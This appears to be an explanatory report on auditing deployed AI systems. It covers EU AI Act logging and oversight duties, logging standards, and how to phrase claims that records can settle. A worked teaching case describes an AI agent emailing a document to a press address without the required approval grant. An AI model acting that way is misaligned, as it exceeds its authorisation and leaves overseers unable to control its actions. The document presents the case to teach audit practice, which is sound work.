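# Internal AI audits of deployed systems: traceability, human intervention and what the records can prove to regulators

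## What an internal AI audit is and which records the law requires

In an internal AI audit, an organisation examines an AI system that it builds or uses and the controls around it. The auditors work for the organisation but do not run the system. A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure, such as a rule that a manager must approve each new version of a model. Auditors work mostly from records: the log that the system writes automatically as it runs, the history of the data behind the model, test results, and the approvals that people gave. They use these to try to establish how a result came about and whether a person could have changed it. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which inputs, versions, settings and people produced a result. Human oversight is the arrangement by which people monitor a system and can correct or stop it.

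Suppose a lender operating in the European Union uses an AI system to recommend approval or refusal on 10,000 loan applications a month, all from private individuals. A loan officer sees each recommendation and makes the final decision. The lender tells its regulator that it can trace every decision and that its officers can overrule the system. Each application produces two events, the system's recommendation and the officer's decision. The first may be recorded in the AI system's log and the second in the software that pays out the loans. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that links technical events to the human decisions that authorised them. The auditors have to find out whether the lender has such a trail or two unconnected stores of data.

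People often confuse auditing with other activities that use the same records. In monitoring, operators routinely watch a live system. The lender might have a dashboard that raises an alarm when the weekly refusal rate jumps, and an auditor would check whether anyone responded to the alarm. Pre-release evaluation tests a model before it goes into use, for instance on old applications whose repayment history the lender already knows, so it cannot show what officers later did with the model's recommendations. In certification, a body attests that a product or management system meets a stated standard. An external audit may examine the same things as an internal one, but a party outside the organisation carries it out.

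US bank regulators separate auditing from model testing in much the same way. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), internal audit evaluates whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and effective, and whether staff follow the related policies. It would generally not repeat model development or validation. So if the lender's data scientists have already measured the model's accuracy, the auditor does not need to measure it again, but does need to know who measured it, what data they used, how independent they were, and what happened to the problems they found.

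Accountability, auditability and auditing also mean different things. Accountability is the goal. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts, and adds that only organisations can bear it, since algorithms are not moral or legal agents. Auditability is whether the system and its surroundings leave enough evidence for someone who did not run the system to check what happened. Auditing is the process of checking. An organisation can have one without another. The lender, for example, might accept full responsibility for a wrongful refusal and still be unable to explain it because nobody kept the inputs. It might also keep excellent logs that no auditor examines.

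### The 2020 framework

When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, Raji and colleagues recount, corporate auditors kept to their manual procedures and audited "around the computer". The Equity Funding scandal of the 1970s and the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. An AI auditor who only read the lender's policy documents and interviewed its managers would, like those early auditors, leave the system itself unexamined.

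Raji and her co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed a procedure for doing better. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and named the result SMACTR after its five stages:

- **Scoping.** The auditors fix the objective of the audit by reviewing the system's intended use and the principles that the company has declared, and they write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
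- **Mapping.** They establish who built which part of the system, interview those people, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, which is a methodical search of a design for the ways it could fail.
- **Artifact collection.** Against a checklist, they gather the documents that development should have produced, including model cards (a model's intended use and measured performance) and datasheets (how a dataset came about and what it is fit for).
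- **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, and rank each risk by how likely and how severe the failure would be.
- **Reflection.** They compare the results with the declared principles, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers, and write up the audit.

The paper follows two invented clients through these stages. One wants a smile detector for photo booths, and the audit ends in repairs such as retraining on more diverse faces or making the automatic trigger optional. The other wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A missed case may lead to a child's death and a false alarm may break up a family, so the audit may end with the company stalling or cancelling the project. The paper places the audit before release, plainly so that it can stop a launch.

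That placement limits what the framework can do for a deployed system. Its main record is the algorithmic design history file, an idea taken from medical device makers, who must document each step of a product's design. The file lets a reader reconstruct the key decisions made during development. At the lender, it would show why the team chose one set of training data over another, but not what the model recommended on a given day or whether the officer agreed. Raji and colleagues also recommend adversarial testing of products already on the market. But an auditor of a running system must also determine whether a control worked over a period, and only records made during that period can show this.

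A related difficulty arises in the artifact collection stage, where the paper allows auditors to require the product team to write missing documents after the fact, or to write them themselves. This seems sensible for improving an engineering process, but it produces poor evidence for a regulator. A document written in the week of the audit records what people remember or would like to have done, and an auditor who wrote it is no longer checking someone else's work.

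The main argument for internal audits is that internal auditors can see the training data and intermediate models, while trade secrecy often limits external auditors to a model's outputs. But Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they examine, and an audit can turn into reputation management. In aviation and pharmaceuticals, whose practices they draw on, internal audit is only one check within a larger system that regulation requires.

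### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has provided such regulation for AI in the European Union since 1 August 2024. Its record-keeping duties apply mainly to systems it classes as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that these include AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons, as the lender's system does. The officer's final say probably does not change the classification. The 2024 text exempts some systems that merely prepare a human assessment, but not those that profile people, and estimating whether a person will repay is clearly profiling.

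The Act divides its duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it in its own work. A lender that buys its system from a vendor is a deployer, while one that builds its own and uses it under its own name is also a provider and has both sets of duties.

**Logging (Article 12).** The European Commission's *Article 12* page carries the record-keeping rule in its 2024 wording, and the rule is short. A high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. To give a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, the log must be able to capture events relevant for three uses:

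1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
2. supporting the provider's monitoring of the system after it reaches the market;
3. supporting the deployer's own monitoring of the system in operation.

This duty requires that the system be able to keep a log, but it leaves the contents of the log almost entirely open. It does not require the lender's system to record the model version, the applicant's data as the model received them, or the reasons behind a recommendation. A provider has to decide which events are "relevant", and two competent providers could draw up quite different lists.

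Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The log must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last item relates to Article 14, which requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law has no equivalent requirement for the log of a loan refusal to name the people involved.

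**Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26).** Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

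These demanding requirements concern the means of intervention. In the 2024 text, neither article expressly requires anyone to record each intervention. The lender could satisfy Article 14 with a working override button and still have no record of how often its officers pressed it. To show a regulator that officers do overrule the system, the lender will need records beyond those the oversight articles specify.

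**Retention (Articles 19 and 26).** Providers, under Article 19, and deployers, under Article 26(6), must keep the automatic logs that are under their control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If the lender keeps logs for six months, it will have 60,000 applications on file at any time. Six months is short for credit, because an applicant refused in January might complain in September, and a loan that an officer wrongly approved may take two years to default.

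A period that suits the purpose of a lending system is arguably longer than the minimum. Both articles also require financial institutions to keep the logs as part of the documentation they maintain under financial services law, which may set a longer period. The lender's duty covers only logs under its control. If a vendor hosts the model, some of the logs may be on the vendor's servers and outside that duty, so the lender would have to cover them by contract.

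Article 72 requires the provider to run a documented post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on how its high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, to check whether they still comply. Much of that data can only come from deployers. If the lender bought its system, the vendor will learn that officers reverse a third of the refusals in some region only if the lender records the reversals and passes them on. The original Act empowered the Commission to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

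The same regulation postponed most of these duties. They were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which hold the classification rules and Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, now apply on two dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III | credit assessment, employment, education | 2 December 2027 |
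| Systems in regulated products under Annex I | medical devices, toys | 2 August 2028 |

The new Article 113 sets both dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses that move to the earlier date, so the date for the lender is 2 December 2027. The postponement does not mention the later chapter that contains Article 72. However, Article 72 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed, so on a natural reading it has little effect before the same dates.

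The Act gives a grace period to high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date. According to the recitals of the EU's amending regulation, a system qualifies if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market or in service before that date, provided that the design stays unchanged. If the design changes significantly, all the provider duties apply. This rule is hard to apply to a credit model that its provider retrains and adjusts every few months. To rely on the grace period, the provider would need a version history showing that none of those adjustments significantly changed the design.

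### The two logging standards

Article 12 leaves the contents of a log to technical standards. The relevant ones are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that covers logging among other topics. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international text supplies the technical foundation and the European one fits it to the AI Act. Of the two, only the European text carries legal weight, because a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to conform to the Act.

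The German electrotechnical association VDE reviewed both drafts in late 2025. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 has three triggers for a log entry: routine operation, automated checks of performance or safety, and human oversight, meaning interventions by users or operators. The third trigger would close much of the gap in the Act, since a system built to this draft would write an entry when a loan officer intervenes. Each entry should record details of any error (code, message, severity, impact), the steps taken to handle it (retries, fallbacks, escalation, recovery), and context such as time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Other clauses cover storage and who may read, write or delete logs. The draft imposes no fixed schema, though an annex offers a sample data structure.

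Most of the detail in that summary concerns errors that the software can detect, which is more useful to an engineer diagnosing a crash than to an auditor of lending decisions. When the lender's model recommends refusing a creditworthy applicant, the software runs normally and logs no error code. An auditor would have to find the mistake in the ordinary log entries, and the standard lets the log's designer decide how much those entries contain.

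The European draft follows the Act's structure more closely. VDE lists requirements on implementing the log, using risk management to identify which events to record, logging for the provider's and the deployer's monitoring, the contents of the instructions for use, and remote biometric identification. The risk management requirement matters most for the lender, because it means the provider should be able to produce a list of events to log, with reasons, which an auditor can compare with what the system actually records.

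Neither text was final in early June 2026, when Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which implies publication during the year, but still marks its European version as a final draft. A provider designing a log before the European standard is complete can follow the international text as good practice, but doing so brings no legal presumption.

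### Guidance outside the EU

The US guidance on model risk, issued on 17 April 2026 by the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, is much less strict about records. It replaces a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to the guidance, it is common industry practice to keep an inventory of models with enough information to understand the models' individual and combined risks, and documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. The guidance does not require logs or set a retention period. It is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it, but regulators may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management.

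The guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It therefore applies to a lender's conventional credit-scoring model but not to a system that has a large language model read the application and draft a recommendation, even though that system does the same job and is probably harder to trace. The regulators excluded such systems because they are new and changing fast, and left each bank to decide on suitable controls through its own risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

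For generative systems, the more specific guidance comes from COSO, a private body sponsored by five US-based accounting, finance and audit associations, whose internal control framework many companies already use. COSO released the guidance on 23 February 2026, according to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026). The guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett et al., 2026), applies the existing framework to generative AI. Because such a system can be confidently wrong, the guidance recommends that an organisation treat each output as an assertion that needs evidence. Where a system affects something significant, the guidance calls for logs of the prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins, in enough detail to support an investigation or an audit. It also calls for a history of who approved each change to a prompt or a threshold,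 and for keeping the power to configure the system separate from the power to approve its outputs.

This list is far more concrete than Article 12, though nobody is legally bound to follow it. Emett and colleagues tie the amount of evidence to how far people rely on the AI's output, and they warn against documentation so extensive that it recreates the burden the technology was supposed to lift. Their working definition of reliance comes from financial reporting. A manager who approves an accounting entry after looking only at the AI's match is relying on the AI, and the organisation should keep the prompt, the configuration, the model version, the reasoning behind any sampling and a record of how exceptions were handled. If the manager instead redoes the match, on all items or a sample, and documents the review, that does not count as reliance, and lighter evidence may be enough.

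The distinction applies fairly well to lending. An officer who reads the recommendation and clicks "approve" has relied on the system, unlike one who works through the applicant's income and debts before deciding. Both decisions may look identical in the lender's files, with a name, a time and the word "approved".

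## Stating a claim so that records can settle it

An auditor has to define a claim precisely before looking for records that bear on it. An entry with only the word "approved" is good evidence if the lender told its regulator only that an officer signs off every decision, but it proves very little if the lender said that officers assess each applicant for themselves.

Many claims are too vague for records to settle. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) considers statements that firms make about AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as an email program to carry out tasks on their own. No record could show whether the claim "our agent is safe" is true, because the firm has not said what it would count as unsafe, in which uses, or over what period. "A person approves every external email" seems easier to check, since software can log both approvals and emails, but the firm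 still has not said whether clicking "confirm" in a chat window counts as approval, whether one approval can cover ten emails, or whether the claim holds for last March or only since the latest update. Two competent auditors could read the same files and disagree, and the firm could wait to see the files before deciding what it had meant.

### Four elements and three verdicts

For Zhao, a claim about an agent is auditable when someone has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

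1. the policy against which the auditor will judge the actions, including its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records that the auditor needs and can obtain, with the writer of each;
4. the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict.

The writer of a record is the person or software that creates it. The definition should include writers because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The decision rule has to be set before the firm reads its logs, because a firm that has already read them can usually find some rule that it passes.

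Most claims about approvals are that every action of some kind met a policy. Such a claim can receive one of three verdicts. It is *contradicted* when the required records show that at least one authenticated action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation is an omission, such as an approval that nobody gave, the record that should contain the missing item must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy. In all other cases it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record.

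The idea of an undecidable verdict comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping group. It classifies each action as complying with a policy, violating it, or undecidable because the record contains too little information. The paper proves that if a policy depends on a field missing from the relevant log entries, no number of other entries can make up for it. It calls this "not a deep result", but it matters in practice. Suppose the lender's policy is that only senior officers may refuse a loan. If the log has no field for the officer's grade, the lender can't show that it followed the policy, however many entries it stores.

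Some claims need a different decision rule. To check the claim that "the deployed agent is the one we documented", an auditor compares the versions of the model, tools and approval gates in the run record with those in force. A claim that rests on a test score needs to name the version tested and compare the score with that of a trivial method. Zhao illustrates this with a benchmark for methods that spot agents whose settings give them more privileges than their task needs. One set of rules scores 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 where misses and false alarms both lower the score, but a method that flags every agent scores 0.601. Across the benchmark's six data sources, the rules' score ranges from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of them the rules do slightly worse than flagging every agent. A firm that quoted only the overall score would be accurate but would give little evidence of how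 the rules would perform on its own agents.

### The email case

Zhao works through one case in detail, using records invented for teaching, without running an agent. A firm's document agent can read the folder for one legal matter, summarise it and email documents. Three separate systems keep records. The agent writes its own log. An authorisation server issues and logs permissions, called grants. Every external email must pass through a mail gateway, which logs each delivery and computes a hash of each attachment (a fingerprint that changes if the file does).

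The firm's policy, P-7, requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant that lists the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, and grants the agent obtains for itself do not count. The auditable version of the firm's claim is that every external email the agent sent with an attachment between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. The case then examines this claim under five states of evidence, labelled A to E.

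In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent write to any address, although the task involves a single outside lawyer. The missing restriction is a useful finding, but the auditor cannot settle the claim about March, because the configuration shows what the agent could do and contains no record of what it sent.

In State B, the records from the three systems match for an email of 4 March. The authorisation server logged a user's approval of the grant at 10:02:11, the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, and the recipient and hash are the same throughout. This email met the policy, but the claim as a whole still lacks support because the auditor would have to match every other March delivery in the same way.

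In State C, the agent sent a document to a press address two days later, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under the user's account, but no grant. The authorisation server's log has no grant covering the email, and it is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued one. The records therefore contradict the claim. The user may well have wanted to send the document, but P-7 requires a grant, which ties the approval to a particular recipient and file, and a chat confirmation does not do that.

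State D concerns another email. The agent's log again has no grant for it, and the entry also lacks the identifier that would link it to the other systems. This time, though, the firm has lost the authorisation server's log for that hour during a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the auditor cannot report a violation, and the verdict on this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping.

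In State E, the agent's log has valid signatures, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The authorisation server has no grant for the extra email, so the agent broke the policy if it sent that email. But a person may have used the same account, in which case the email falls outside the claim. The verdict on this email is undecidable until another record, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it. The valid signatures do not help because they authenticate only the entries in the log.

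The State C email alone contradicts the March claim. Without it, the records could not settle the claim, but the firm would know fairly precisely what to fix. It would need to add the linking identifier to every entry and have the gateway record which program sends each email.

Zhao acknowledges that the method is untested. To test it, researchers could plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete fields or whole logs, and measure how often the method leads to the right verdict, how often it leads to a false contradiction, and how long each check takes. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether auditors would apply the definitions consistently to real, messy logs. Most claims about real agents might also turn out to be undecidable, in which case the method would be a good guide to building logs but less useful for judging existing systems.

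### Why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

The State C email was enough to settle the March claim, but the State B email, despite its matching records, settled only its own case. The same difference arises with any claim that contains the word "every". One refusal that no officer reviewed contradicts the claim that officers reviewed every March refusal. Finding 3,000 reviewed refusals supports the claim only if the auditor also has good reason to believe there were no others.

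It is hard to show that no violation occurred when the audited party keeps all the records, since a log that omits an action can look exactly like one from a month when the action never happened. Supporting the claim therefore requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, such as a record outside the audited party's control that would show one. Zhao proves this within a simple model of who writes which records.

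A single action can contradict a claim, but only if the auditor can establish that the action is genuine and within the claim's scope. The auditor could not establish this for the extra email in State E. If the violation is a missing approval, the log of approvals must also be complete. State D did not meet this condition, so its records could not contradict the claim.

Because of this asymmetry, a firm with complete records risks having its claim contradicted, while a firm that loses its logs may only have its claim found "undecidable". Requiring the auditor to name the missing record and report its loss removes some of that advantage. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information. For a claim made to a regulator, it seems natural for the firm to bear it, because the firm chose to make the claim and could have kept the records. But that is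 a rule about the burden of proof, which the law or the regulator would have to set.

### What the method takes from accounting

The four elements adapt the conditions under which a practitioner may accept an assurance engagement, an examination intended to increase other people's confidence in a statement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for professional accountants, set out these conditions in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). That standard covers assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information.

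The standard requires suitable criteria, meaning ones that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The practitioner must also expect to be able to obtain the necessary evidence. Vague descriptions of expectations do not count as suitable criteria, so the claim "our agent is safe" does not meet the standard. In Zhao's version, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence.

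An AI audit can also borrow from the IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019), which deals with the risk of misstatements in financial accounts. The Singapore standard based on it, ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised 2021)* (2021), lists the assertions that an auditor may test. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions and events happened and pertain to the entity. Completeness means that the records include every transaction and event that they should. To test occurrence in the email case, the auditor takes each entry in the agent's log and looks for the delivery at the gateway. To test completeness, the auditor looks for each of the gateway's deliveries in the agent's log. Only the completeness test would reveal the extra email in State E.

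The method leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, all of which a professional engagement would address. According to ISCA, information in financial accounts is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence users' economic decisions. Zhao's rule has no such threshold, so one bad email among ten thousand contradicts the claim just as a thousand would. This is fair to a firm that said "every", but a regulator will want to know how many emails were bad. The lender could instead claim that officers review at least 99% of refusals. One exception would then not disprove the claim, and the auditor would need to estimate the review rate.

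Sampling matters because the "supported" verdict requires every action in scope to conform. Software can easily match a month's deliveries to a month's grants. If a person has to read each file, the auditor will check only some of them, and how many to check is a separate statistical question.

Independence is the most serious omission for internal audit. Under IAASB's standard, a practitioner may not accept an engagement if there is reason to believe that the ethical requirements, including independence, will not be met. Independence covers the practitioner's state of mind and how the relationship looks from outside, and the accountants' ethical code addresses employment with the client, among other matters. The lender's internal auditors are its employees. They can apply the four elements and the three verdicts, but a regulator should not read the result as an independent practitioner's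 opinion. Zhao similarly says that the verdicts are not assurance opinions.

The two approaches also require different degrees of certainty. Under the assurance standard, evidence is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive", and in the stricter form of engagement the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Zhao's "supported" verdict is closer to a proof, since it requires evidence that no violation went unrecorded. An auditor can rarely be certain that no email could bypass the gateway, so even this verdict will usually depend on some judgement.

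### The lender's claim, element by element

The lender tells its regulator that "a loan officer reviews every refusal". "Reviews" could mean anything from glancing at a screen to working through the applicant's finances. "Refusal" could mean the AI system's recommendation or the lender's final decision, and these differ whenever an officer overrules the system. The claim also lacks a period, a policy version and any mention of records. Suppose the lender rewrites it as follows, with a policy that it has named R-2:

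| Element | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | R-2, version 1. Before a refusal letter goes out, a signed-in loan officer with authority to approve the loan must open the application, enter their own estimate of what the applicant can afford to repay, and record a decision with a reason. |
| Actions and period | Every application from a private individual for which the lender sent a refusal letter from 1 to 31 March 2028, whatever the AI system recommended. |
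| Records and writers | Application register (intake software); recommendation log (AI system); decision record (loan software, which the AI team cannot edit); dispatch log (an outside firm that sends all the lender's letters). |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if a refusal letter went out and a complete decision record contains no review that met R-2 beforehand. Supported if the dispatch log is complete for March and every refusal letter matches such a review. Otherwise undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. |
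| Out of reach | Whether the officer gave the application real thought, and whether the refusal was right. |

The policy needs the most care. If it required only a click on "refuse", the records would easily support the claim, but the regulator would learn almost nothing about oversight. The officer's own estimate is evidence of work beyond repeating the AI system's recommendation, although a hurried officer might still copy a figure from the screen. R-2 must also specify whether an officer may refuse a batch of applications at once. P-7 allowed a person to approve several documents for one recipient together, but R-2 requires a separate estimate for each applicant, which rules out most batches.

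Refusal letters define the scope because the letter is the point at which a refusal affects someone. The scope therefore includes cases in which the officer refused an application that the system had recommended approving. It leaves out applicants who gave up or never received an answer, but the auditor can look for them in the application register. If 10,000 applications came in during March, each should be approved, refused, withdrawn or still open. An application with none of these statuses may be a refusal for which the lender never sent a letter.

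Whether the claim can be supported depends on who writes the records. If the AI system drafted the letters, sent them and also wrote the decision record, a refusal that skipped the officer might leave no trace outside that system. The outside mailing firm provides the independent record, as the gateway did for the emails. Its log should contain only what the comparison requires, such as an application number, letter type and time, because the auditor does not need the applicant's finances to count letters.

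Applying the decision rule is then fairly mechanical. If a refusal letter went out at 09:14 and the only decision by an officer is timed at 09:20, the records contradict the claim, provided the clocks agree and the decision record is complete. If the loan software lost its records for one afternoon, the verdict on that afternoon's letters is undecidable. If the lender can show only that its software has a compulsory review screen, it is in the same position as the email firm in State A.

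### The objection that narrow claims prove too little

A firm can make a claim much easier to satisfy by rewriting it. Zhao concedes that the March claim is narrower than the statement it replaced, since it leaves out emails without attachments, accepts the approval of a batch, and covers only one version of the policy. But an email can disclose a secret without an attachment. The lender could likewise adopt a policy that counts opening a file for one second as a review, and then report truthfully that its records support the claim. It could also limit its claims to refusals, though an applicant who receives a loan they cannot repay may be worse off than one who receives none.

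One reply is that the loose claim was no better, because nothing in the records could have refuted "our agent is safe", whereas the March claim was specific enough to be proved wrong. A regulator can also see how the claim was narrowed by comparing the two wordings, and can ask about anything that was dropped. This is easier when the claim states what it does not establish, and Zhao's worksheet has an entry for that. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which builds on Zhao's result, requires an explicit limitation and points to other evidence formats that include one.

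But disclosing a limitation does not make a trivial claim important. The IAASB's assurance standard is more helpful here because it addresses this problem. When an engagement covers only part of a larger subject, the practitioner may need to consider whether that part meets the users' needs, and whether the organisation is leaving out more significant activities with less favourable results. Criteria are complete only if they omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the users' decisions. Criteria written for a particular engagement are unsuitable if the resulting report misleads its users. Under the standard, it is desirable for the users or the party engaging the practitioner to acknowledge that such criteria suit the users' purposes. The standard also discourages narrowing a claim partway through an engagement. The practitioner may not agree to change the terms without reasonable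 justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change.

This suggests that the lender should show R-2 to the regulator before March and ask whether it describes what the regulator means by a review. The regulator would be unlikely to accept a one-second policy. It would also be sensible to agree on several claims together, including one about approvals, so that the lender cannot report only on the decisions it handles best.

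These safeguards meet the objection only in part. They rely on professional judgement and on a practitioner who can refuse an engagement with misleading terms, which an employee may find difficult. Zhao's definition alone includes no test of whether a claim is worth checking. Also, not every important requirement can be written as a policy that records can settle. Nian and colleagues confine their framework to rules that a machine can check, such as one requiring a user's prior approval for a tool. A machine could not check whether "the officer considered the applicant's circumstances fairly", even with a more detailed log. To judge that, someone would have to reread the files or test whether officers notice when the system's recommendation is wrong.

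## Recording decisions while the system runs

The lender's claim about its March refusals depends on four records, and the lender has to design them before March begins. If nobody stores the income figure that the model received, it cannot be recovered from the log later. The AI Act leaves most of a log's contents unspecified, so each system architect derives a separate set of fields from the legal text. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) calls this practice ad hoc.

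### Which events to record

In a non-binding guide for companies, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests that an organisation review the measures it has taken against each risk and ask whether it will need evidence of any event. If so, it writes down why it needs the record, what the record should cover, which fields it will contain and who is responsible for it. One risk at the lender is that software misreads an applicant's payslip. The measure against it is an alert when the image is unclear, so the lender would record the alert and what the officer did about it.

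A log designed only around known risks would leave out events that looked normal at the time. A wrongful refusal usually looks normal because the model recommends it, the officer agrees, and no alarm goes off. The lender therefore needs to log every recommendation and decision, every change to the refusal threshold, and any hours when the AI system was down and officers decided without it.

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which proposes a tool for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, counts logging only a sample as a gap, along with missing event types, missing fields and entries that lack a link to the model version. The fields it calls mandatory are its own reading of the Act, which has no such list for credit systems. But its objection to sampling holds whenever the lender makes a claim about every application. If the lender logged one application in ten, it would save storage, but 9,000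 applications a month would have no entry.

### One loan refusal, field by field

On 14 March 2028 the AI system recommends refusing a loan of €12,000 over four years, and an officer agrees. The full record combines entries from all four writers.

| Writer | Field | Entry | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake software | Application number, repeated in every other record | 28-03-04417 | The link between the four records |
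| AI system | Time of recommendation | 10:41:07 | Whether the recommendation came before the officer's decision |
| AI system | Model version and settings | Version 4.2; refuse above a 15% predicted chance of default | Which model to rerun, and whether a fault found later affects this case |
| AI system | Inputs as received | Net income €2,150 a month; debt payments €640 a month | Whether the model misjudged correct data or received wrong data |
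| AI system | Source of each input | Income: automatic reading of payslip | Where a wrong figure came from |
| AI system | Output | 19% chance of default; refuse | What advice the officer received |
| AI system | Alerts | Payslip image unclear | Whether the officer had a warning to act on |
| Loan software | Officer and authority | Officer 417; may approve up to €20,000 | Who decided, and whether that person could have approved the loan |
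| Loan software | Items opened | Application and recommendation, 10:52:30; payslip not opened | Whether the officer looked at the evidence or only at the advice |
| Loan software | Officer's own estimate | Applicant can afford €190 a month | Evidence of the separate assessment that the policy requires |
| Loan software | Decision, reason and time | Refuse; repayment of €293 too high; 10:58:12 | What the officer decided and why, and whether this came before the letter |
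| Loan software | Policy version | R-2, version 1 | Which rules applied that day |
| Mailing firm | Letter type and time | Refusal; 15:30 | Evidence from outside the lender that a refusal went out |

Suppose the applicant complains that she earns €2,750 a month. The investigator can see from the record that the model received €2,150, that this figure came from the automatic reading of her payslip, and that the officer had a warning but never opened the payslip. If the record omitted the inputs, the investigator might blame the model for the payslip reader's mistake. If it omitted the source of the figure, the investigator would know that the figure was wrong but not whether the applicant had mistyped it. Only the list of opened items shows that the officer's estimate of €190 was not independent, because the officer based it on the same wrong income.

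Most of these fields also appear in AESIA's list of the most common attributes in AI logs. That list includes processor load and response times as well, which are more useful to engineers than to anyone investigating a refusal.

Logs in real systems often have no field for the person who oversaw a result. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing applications built on language models. The developers could then inspect each call to the model and diagnose errors. But the tool was set up to attribute use to a customer organisation, so it could not identify the person overseeing a result. With the same setup, a lender's log would show the lender's name instead of "officer 417". According to the paper, identifying individuals would require changes to the login and logging software and might conflict with data privacy.

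### Where and when to write each entry

The software that carries out an action is usually the best place to record it. At the lender, the loan software changes an application's status to "refused", so it can record every refusal, including any that bypassed the AI system. For an AI agent, the harness, which is the software that runs the agent and calls tools for it, usually keeps the record. A harness can record the agent's work in detail, but it is also part of the system under audit.

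Sharif's Internet-Draft, a working document on internet standards with no official standing, specifies recording before execution, a degree of independence for the recorder, and reason codes for denied actions. Timing matters because software can crash. If the harness writes an entry only after sending an email, a crash between the two steps leaves an email with no record. If it writes an entry only beforehand, the record doesn't show whether the email went out. Writing one entry for the intention and another for the outcome solves most of this problem, because an auditor can then investigate any intention with no recorded outcome.

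*Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, separates the stages further. In its example, an airline's notice of a cancelled flight is evidence that something happened. A planner's package of repairs, such as searching for another flight, is only a proposal until a gate admits it. The committed log entry and the intended outside effect are two further stages. In lending, the recommendation is the proposal, the officer's decision admits it, and the letter is the outside effect. If the lender stores all of these as a single status, "refused", nobody can later tell whether the officer decided before the letter went out.

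### When an agent calls tools

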